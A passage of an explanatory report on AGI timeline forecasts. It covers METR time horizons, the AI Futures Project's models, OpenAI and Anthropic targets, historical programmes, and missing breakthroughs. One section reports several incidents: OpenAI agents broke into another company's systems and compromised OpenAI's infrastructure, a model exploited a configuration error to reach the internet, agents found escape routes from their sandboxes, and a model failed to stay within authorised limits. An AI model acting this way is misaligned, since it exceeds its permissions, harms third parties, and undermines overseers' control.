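Even so, the report's range was too narrow by its own standards. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now treat as typical. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that it used fixed values for hardware prices and algorithmic progress when it should have used distributions. A forecaster who is 90% sure that a growth rate is between 2-fold and 10-fold a year should be uncertain by a factor of more than three about how long it will take to reach even a known target.

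### Time horizons

Computation is an input to an AI system, and Cotra needed the anchors to convert it into a capability. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure capability more directly. It has skilled people complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

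A model with a horizon of 12 hours may therefore finish its work in much less than 12 hours. The tasks cover only certain kinds of work, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything a person does in 12 hours. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic developed in early 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 4 hours at 80%.

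Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but people disagree about the rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The more recent figures may better reflect how developers now train models, but they rest on fewer models and could include a temporary burst. Greenblatt chose 170 days as a compromise and estimated that models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, or mid-2029. That implies between eight and nine doublings, which would take less than three years at four months each.

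METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The table shows when the horizon would reach various lengths if it kept doubling at a constant rate from there.

| Target (in working time) | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.8 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
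| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 9.0 | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| Thirty years (60,000 hours) | 12.3 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2033 |

Requiring three work-years instead of one delays the date by only 6 to 11 months. Uncertainty about the doubling time shifts the date for one work-year by about two years.

By the spring of 2026, the test had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. METR warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and it needs both shorter and longer tasks to do so. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are few results near that length, and one more success or failure can move the estimate by many hours. Adding longer tasks is slow because somebody has to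 find out how long they take people.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an expanded test with much longer tasks, which METR published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach a work-year in May 2028, close to the date for four-month doublings in the table.

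### Tests and ordinary work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. Checkable tasks are easier to train on, because a model can attempt them many times and developers can reward the attempts that succeed. Horizons may therefore grow fastest on the work that METR finds easiest to measure. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

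In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own work. He calculated that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend to the newest models gives task lengths 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

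Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its testers are skilled programmers but usually don't know the project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. That leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

A gap of this kind matters less than it seems if it stays constant. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, so at four months each it would delay the date by 20 months. Naam accepts this reasoning but argues that the growth rates differ too. OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend. If the growth rates do differ, the gap is widening and no fixed delay corrects for it. Five months is a short period, though, and employees may have given the models harder work as they came to trust them.

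### The models behind *AI 2027*

The group behind *AI 2027*, now called the AI Futures Project, combines a trend in capability with a model of how AI speeds up its own development. It mainly forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI that its developer would choose to keep over its human software engineers if it could not keep both. In its original forecast, from 2025, the group extrapolated METR's time horizons to the level at which it expected AI to outperform the best human programmers.

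That version gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 4 months, all future doublings together take 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach a work-year in 22 months, compared with 30 if the doubling time stayed at 4 months. Raising the target a thousandfold would add 12 months instead of 40.

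In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, argued that the group had given little justification for this curve and that it fitted past measurements poorly. The curve's shape also largely determined the forecast, which therefore depended much less on METR's data than readers might have assumed. Even an absurdly short starting horizon would have led to an early date, because the curve fits an infinite number of doublings into a few years.

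There is a reasonable case for some acceleration, since someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year one, and an AI that matched people on projects of every length would have no finite horizon. But these reasons don't establish when the acceleration should start or how strong it should be. Although the model's median was December 2028, Lifland had put his own at 2030 because he suspected that the model contained mistakes he hadn't found. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to right.

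The group released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025 and revised its inputs three months later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. METR's measurements can't show what horizon an automated coder needs, so he based this change on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the lower horizon accounts for about six months of that.

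The group acknowledged the problem in August, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the target. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which they preferred, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

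An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assumed the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the excess, and a target uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with each input.

| Present uplift | Doubling time of the excess | Target uplift | Automated coder |
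|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The group's full model implies a target of 32 in its median case, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift. A target for uplift is easier to justify than one for time horizons, because uplift directly measures how much AI contributes to the work. But present uplift is harder to measure. Anthropic's employees reported that their average uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while a METR study that timed programmers found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

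Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if someone else had chosen the inputs. Lifland and colleagues said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing values, but might still have favoured ones that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he chose his values.

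### When the growth rate changes

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast on the company's own index as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the speed-up at that point. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

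The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided no one deliberately slows development. They use the term for an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

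They calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the simulated futures in which this speed-up occurred by then, and found a median date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations of Anthropic's recent progress gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

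Discarding simulations that don't match the evidence is sound if the model is right and something unlikely has happened. But when a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and it happens three months later, the model may be wrong, in which case the remaining simulations are no more trustworthy than the discarded ones. Lifland and colleagues took this possibility seriously and looked for an error, but reached no firm conclusion. The 1.7 is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, and attributing 80% of that increase to AI would give a factor of about 1.2.

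The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. If the cause was a temporary rise in Anthropic's spending, progress should slow when spending levels off, but if AI caused the speed-up, progress could keep accelerating.

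Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though she also called for far more and better evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the shift towards earlier dates was justified but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He pointed out that small differences in how fast exponential growth accelerates can produce very different dates.

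### What level amounts to AGI?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, objects that even if METR's trend continued perfectly, no one could tell which time horizon corresponds to AGI (interview with Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). AI systems have repeatedly gone from poor to nearly perfect scores on a benchmark, only for people to find another ability that the systems lack, and there may be one or ten such abilities left to master.

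Forecasters usually reply that the exact target hardly matters when growth is exponential. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows from one work-month to thirty work-years in less than three years. This is a good reply to the objection that AGI requires a longer horizon than forecasters assume, but it doesn't address the objection that AGI also requires abilities the horizon doesn't measure, such as choosing which research question to pursue. Moravec's forecast failed for a similar reason. Computers reached the brain's estimated speed, but nobody knew how to make them think.

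Ord still gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred years away. Disagreement about the required time horizon can't explain a range that wide, because at four months per doubling, the 97 years between those limits would allow 291 doublings, enough to multiply the horizon by about 10⁸⁷. The later dates are plausible only if the trend slows or stops, or if AGI depends on something that longer time horizons won't provide.

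## The view that general AI can be scheduled like an engineering project

AI companies can partly set the pace of AI development, while forecasters who extrapolate trends can only observe it. Two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published dates. A developer can order chips and electricity years ahead, raise the money to pay for them and hire staff, much as a builder does. It also has a method that has kept working, which is to train a larger model on more and better data and then let it practise on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If each generation of models is a predictable step towards general AI, the arrival date depends mainly on how quickly a company can pay for each new generation.

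The best evidence for treating general AI as an engineering project comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error in predicting text to the computation used to train it. In the best-known one, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, the error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation, so ten times as much computation reduces the error by about 11%. Shortly after it began training GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final error from test models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, much as shipbuilders test a small hull in a tank.

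But no formula predicts research ability from this error. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that developers will probably get "powerful AI" if the scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer". Like the forecasters who extrapolate time horizons, he has to judge the target level himself. A separate dispute is whether the present method can reach that level without new ideas.

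### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (*Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described these as internal planning goals and admitted that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them".

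On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. The company defined a research intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The announcement included data on how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices. These figures measure how much work researchers gave the agents, but not how much of it the agents did well.

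The success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. The agents needed more steering on more complex tasks, so they probably needed even more help with tasks that would take a person a few days.

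None of this contradicts the definition, because "under human direction" allows any amount of help. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, either. An agent that finished one long task in five, with a researcher correcting it every hour, could arguably qualify. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) complains that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The complaint is fair, although the agents had clearly become more useful by measures that don't depend on the definition. For example, researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help on an internal channel, and attendance had fallen at sessions that several teams held to help with experiments.

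OpenAI's statements that week were also hard to reconcile with one another. Three days earlier it had launched GPT-6 Astra, and Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company thought the model probably marked the start of AGI. OpenAI has long defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Yet it also said that AI could do a research intern's work only under direction, and that an automated researcher was still 18 months away.

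That next target, for March 2028, is similarly open to interpretation. OpenAI now describes the automated researcher as a system that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Supervision could mean approving a research plan once a month or correcting every experiment. The company reports strong progress. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to receive a "high" rating, again from OpenAI itself, for the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

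### Anthropic's "country of geniuses"

Anthropic made a bolder forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on its own for days or weeks at a time. Its developer could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

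*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that Anthropic worded the forecast in several ways. Anthropic wrote "we expect" on its blog, but in the document it submitted, it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei allowed in his original essay that they might take much longer. Redwood assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and put its own at about 6%.

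To make the forecast testable, Redwood proposed that powerful AI should at least be able to do virtually all of a company's AI research without human help. If AI obviously couldn't do that or anything comparable by the start of July 2027, the forecast would have failed. Redwood then assumed fairly smooth progress and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what would have to happen first.

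| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do at the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Not given here | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not given here | Does virtually all AI research |

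Redwood expected progress to be three to four times slower, so that December 2026 would look roughly like the first row. Its main reason was that METR's trend in time horizons pointed to much later dates. It also thought that trend-breaking discoveries happen about once a decade in AI, and that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall progress by only about 70%, because progress also depends on other things, such as computation.

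By September 2026, the best models could reportedly complete tasks of about a working week on METR's tests. Redwood had suggested halving METR's figures because work inside AI companies is messier. Halving gives two and a half days, which falls between the first two rows, so progress was about five months behind the schedule Anthropic needed but well ahead of what Redwood expected. Naam's calculations from company data would put progress much further behind Anthropic's schedule.

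The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews by METR, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive. Taken literally, that is far ahead of the September row, but METR's earlier timed study of programmers measured far smaller gains.

Overall progress was faster than Redwood's side of the argument had expected. METR's November study estimated that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times its earlier rate. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) METR warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*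 (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The forecast is still open in December 2026, but it will probably fail. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Amodei agreed on 30 November that today's AI can't build its successor without people, though he thought it might be able to soon. His own date had already moved by June 2026, when he gave a year or two in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which means mid-2027 to mid-2028.

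Progress in mathematics has come closer to Amodei's description of powerful AI. In late November Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof holds up, it more than satisfies the part of Amodei's definition about proving unsolved theorems. But powerful AI also has to reach that standard in most fields and work without a mathematician's help.

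### Four programmes with dates

Developers who compare their work to the Manhattan Project or Apollo are choosing programmes that succeeded. Two less successful ones also had schedules.

| Programme | What people knew at the start | What they still had to find out | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, from December 1942 | Uranium can sustain a chain reaction | How to make enough bomb material, and how to set it off | Probably the first half of 1945 | First test on 16 July 1945 |
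| Apollo, from May 1961 | The laws of motion, and how to put a person in space | How to build a big enough rocket, land on the Moon and return | End of the 1960s | Landing in July 1969 |
| US magnetic fusion plan, 1976 | Fusion powers the stars and hydrogen bombs | Whether magnets can hold hot gas well enough for a power station | 1990 to 2005, depending on funding | No power station by 2005 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, from 1982 | How to connect many processors and program them in logic | How to make a computer understand ordinary language and use everyday knowledge | About 1992 | Computers built, but without the promised abilities |

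The Manhattan Project's date was close to a modern probability forecast. In December 1942, the month of Fermi's chain reaction, the committee in charge told Roosevelt that there was a small chance of a bomb before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945 and a good chance in the first half of 1945. The first test took place 16 days after that period ended.

Even so, the scientists met a problem that was not in the schedule. In 1944 they found that plutonium made in reactors split spontaneously too often for the bomb they had designed, which fired one piece of plutonium into another. The bomb would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. The laboratory had to switch to a much harder method, implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives. The project could make this change because a small group was already studying implosion, and because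 a uranium bomb of the simpler design was still likely to work.

Apollo's planners had more time to spare than the Manhattan Project did. An early draft of Kennedy's speech gave 1967 as the target for a Moon landing, but NASA officials persuaded the White House to change it to the end of the decade. The program needed the extra time. Engineers couldn't explain from theory why the fuel in the giant F-1 engine burned unevenly, sometimes destroying the engine, and they spent years finding a fix by trial and error. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad and stopped crewed flights for about 20 months.

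The 1976 American fusion plan made the date of a demonstration power station depend on funding. The station would be running in 1990 with the largest budget, in 1993, 1998 or 2005 with smaller ones, and might never be built with the smallest. Congress didn't provide the larger budgets, and spending later fell below even the lowest level in the plan, so the plan's dates were never tested.

There is good reason to doubt the dates in the 1976 fusion plan, because its planners did not know about two effects that physicists discovered later. In the early 1980s, physicists found that the gas in their machines lost heat faster as they heated it more strongly. In 1982, a German team discovered by accident a state in which the gas held heat about twice as well. More money might have brought these discoveries forward, but nobody could have calculated by how much.

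Japan's Fifth Generation project received more than 50 billion yen over ten years. Its engineers built the parallel computers they had planned, along with an operating system and software, roughly on schedule. But the computers couldn't hold a conversation or reason about everyday life, because that required a breakthrough nobody had made.

In both programmes that met their deadlines, scientists had shown that the central effect worked, or understood the physics well enough to calculate it, before anyone promised to finish by a given year. The remaining unknowns were about components, and engineers could try several designs for these at once. Governments paid whatever the work cost, and the dates left some room for surprises. Four famous cases can't establish a general rule, though, and it is easier to see which problems only needed engineering after engineers have solved them.

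Today's language models already do some research tasks, and in that respect a developer could reasonably call them AI's first chain reaction, a working example that now has to get bigger. But as Fermi's team added layers of uranium and graphite, he used neutron counts to predict which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. No comparable theory predicts how much computation would turn a model into an automated researcher. Until one exists, the March 2028 date resembles the fusion plan's dates at least as much as it resembles Apollo's.

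### What a target adds to a forecast

Kennedy's target of landing a man on the Moon had a clear meaning that NASA couldn't change. "Automated research intern" is a much more flexible term, so a company can partly meet a target of building one by choosing what the term means.

Whoever applies a definition can also use the same freedom to delay an announcement. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, which requires roughly double the earlier pace. In its stock market listing documents, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that the company has already met it. METR's estimate was slightly below a doubling, and its interval includes values above and below that level, so the estimate alone can't settle whether the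 threshold has been met.

Targets also help companies raise money and attract staff. OpenAI announced its two dates on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. That doesn't show that it chose the dates for investors, but an investor is likely to prefer an AI company that promises results by 2028 to one that promises them by 2045, and engineers choosing an employer may feel the same way. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. A statement in listing documents deserves somewhat more weight than one in a livestream, because a company can face lawsuits for misleading buyers, although "may imminently" commits Anthropic to very little.

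Setting a target date can also help bring about the event. Kennedy's speech led Congress to increase NASA's budget until it peaked at over 4% of federal spending. From the 1990s, chip makers published shared roadmaps with dates for each new generation of chips. Equipment suppliers prepared their machines for those dates because they expected everyone else to do the same. The industry kept up its rapid progress for years partly because its members planned for it.

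Suppose a company thinks it has a 40% chance of building an automated researcher by March 2028 if it stays silent and keeps its present budget, and a 60% chance if it announces the date and the announcement doubles its budget. An outsider who treats the announcement as a forecast needs to know which probability it expresses. The outsider should also check that the money arrived, because the announcement provides little evidence about the date if it didn't.

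A forecast can also make what it predicts less likely. Amodei's expectation that AI will soon be able to build its successors is a main reason he now wants a legal limit on how fast companies let that happen. If legislators enact one, AI may start building its successors later than he predicted.

### Dates that depend on decisions

OpenAI's response to a security incident in 2026 shows how such decisions affect a schedule. In July, its agents broke into another company's systems during a test and compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down part of its training system, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety work.

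OpenAI imposed more restrictions on 7 August, when it found signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. But researchers switched to other models, and the increase there offset about 85% of the drop. Based on OpenAI's published percentages, total computing power used for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2%. Researchers could therefore continue much of their other work while training of their most advanced model was restricted, and the company still declared that it had met its September target on time.

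The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found several. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, although OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

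The press also reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Mowshowitz confirms in *AI #195* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale by 19 November. Customers therefore waited perhaps a month longer for a new model than OpenAI had intended.

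The two training pauses were short, totaling 25 days, or about 5% of the 18 months between September 2026 and March 2028. Uncertainty about whether capabilities double every four months or every seven matters much more to a forecast. But the pauses show that a company with the money, the chips and a working method can still decide to stop. Pachocki, who presented OpenAI's dates in 2025, now hopes the whole industry will slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI doesn't commit to building self-improving AI as fast as it can, so it could deliberately miss its March 2028 date.

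Anthropic has since announced a longer delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with the model's security and alignment by then, and it has stopped releasing new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Unless a model Anthropic has already trained turns out to be good enough, the delay makes powerful AI by early 2027 even less likely, because a model that starts training in January has little time to finish.

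Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If only one of them stops, the date when someone first builds general AI may hardly change.

A rule that applied to all of them could have a larger effect. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, roughly one every six weeks. Under a 90-day rule, a model finished in mid-July couldn't have helped build its successors until mid-October, when two of them would already have been trained. How far this would postpone an automated researcher depends on how much of the recent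 speed-up came from the newest models, which outsiders can't check.

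## Does general AI still need new ideas?

A date like OpenAI's March 2028 makes sense if developers can reach general AI by training larger models and refining known methods, because the remaining work is then largely engineering. If they still lack an idea, the work includes a breakthrough that nobody can schedule.

Everyone expects developers to keep making small improvements, which forecasters already count as algorithmic progress. People disagree about whether general AI also needs a new idea as important as the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The answer depends partly on how capable an AI must be to count as general. Someone could think that an automated coder needs no such idea but that an AI with Einstein's creativity needs two.

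### How many ideas are missing?

Amodei comes closest to saying that general AI needs no new ideas. In a February 2026 podcast interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he still believed what he had written in 2017 in "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". On this view, clever new methods matter little compared with the amount of computation, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training goal that keeps producing gains as the model grows, and a few techniques for keeping the calculations stable.

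Amodei thinks reinforcement learning follows the same pattern as earlier training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of mostly literary texts and did poorly on other kinds of writing, while GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web text and began to generalise. Developers started reinforcement learning with maths contests, and he expects similar generalisation as they add code and many other kinds of work. He is 90% confident of a "country of geniuses" within ten years. His remaining doubt is split equally between upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan and tasks whose results are hard to check, such as making a fundamental scientific discovery.

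Patel objected that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need specially built exercises to learn Excel. Amodei partly agreed. He found it puzzling that models train on trillions of words while people learn from far fewer, but he guessed that the difference wouldn't matter. He suggested that training a model falls somewhere between human evolution and a human lifetime of learning, so training has to supply much that a baby's brain already contains.

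Yudkowsky's guess, as MIRI reports it, is that developers need zero to two more innovations as significant as the transformer.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, gives a similar range. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI probably needs "one or two more big breakthroughs". His main candidate is continual learning. A model stops learning when its training ends. Users can put new information into its context window, the text it can consult while working, but this doesn't change the model itself. In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, an interview from April, he agreed that the current workarounds are "duct tape". A window of a million tokens (words or parts of words) is enough for most documents but holds only about 20 minutes of live video. By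 then he thought there was about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas were missing.

His dates have moved more than his list of missing abilities. In January he thought AGI was five to ten years away. By October, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected it within two to three years, which moved the middle of his range from about 2033 to 2029. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an older list of missing abilities that included reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. In April he named long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and continual learning. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of his new confidence to progress with AI agents, and adds that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention.

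Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also spoke to Patel, in November 2025. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away.

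Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own company, expects the most change. Alliancy, a French business publication, quoted him in September 2026 as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the physical world works, largely from video. Most of the detail in a video can't be predicted pixel by pixel, so his designs predict a simplified description of what will happen next and use it to plan. Hassabis also considers such "world models" essential, but he is sure that large models like today's will be a key component of AGI.

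LeCun's record gives some reason to treat his view with caution. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. His mistake was about what text can teach, which is central to his case. But a model can describe a moving table correctly and still be useless at controlling a robot.

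Ord thinks the dispute depends on how AI research advances. Progress may come mostly from hill-climbing, in which researchers make small changes to the current design and keep those that help. Or it may require rare conceptual advances, such as connectionism, the idea that intelligence can come from networks of simple units. He told Wiblin he doesn't know which is right, and that explosive growth is possible if hill-climbing is enough.

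People who disagree about whether general AI needs new ideas can still give similar dates for it. In October 2024, LeCun saw no disagreement between his own estimate of up to a decade and Altman's "several thousand days", which LeCun converted to six to nine years. But he expected a longer tail of late dates, which is where a missing idea has most of its effect.

### What a missing idea does to a date

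Suppose, for illustration, that researchers find one needed idea every four years on average, at random times. If one idea is missing, the chance of finding it within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/4). If two are missing, the chance of finding both is lower, at 1 − e^(−*t*/4)(1 + *t*/4), because researchers may have found only one by then.

| Ideas missing | Average pace | Median wait | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
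| One | One every 4 years | 2.8 years | 0.4 to 9.2 years |
| Two | One every 4 years | 6.7 years | 2.1 to 15.6 years |
| One | One every 2 years | 1.4 years | 0.2 to 4.6 years |
| Two | One every 2 years | 3.4 years | 1.1 to 7.8 years |
| One | One every 4 years at first, with the pace doubling every 2 years | 1.9 years | 0.4 to 4.1 years |
| Two | One every 4 years at first, with the pace doubling every 2 years | 3.5 years | 1.6 to 5.4 years |

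A second missing idea makes the most difference to the earliest dates. At the slowest pace, the chance of finding every missing idea within a year is 22% if one is missing and under 3% if two are. If the pace accelerates, the latest dates change most. With two ideas missing, acceleration moves the late end of the interval ten years earlier and the early end only about six months earlier.

The wait for new ideas ends when someone finds the last one, but developers then have to build something with it, which can take years. More than five years passed between the publication of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT.

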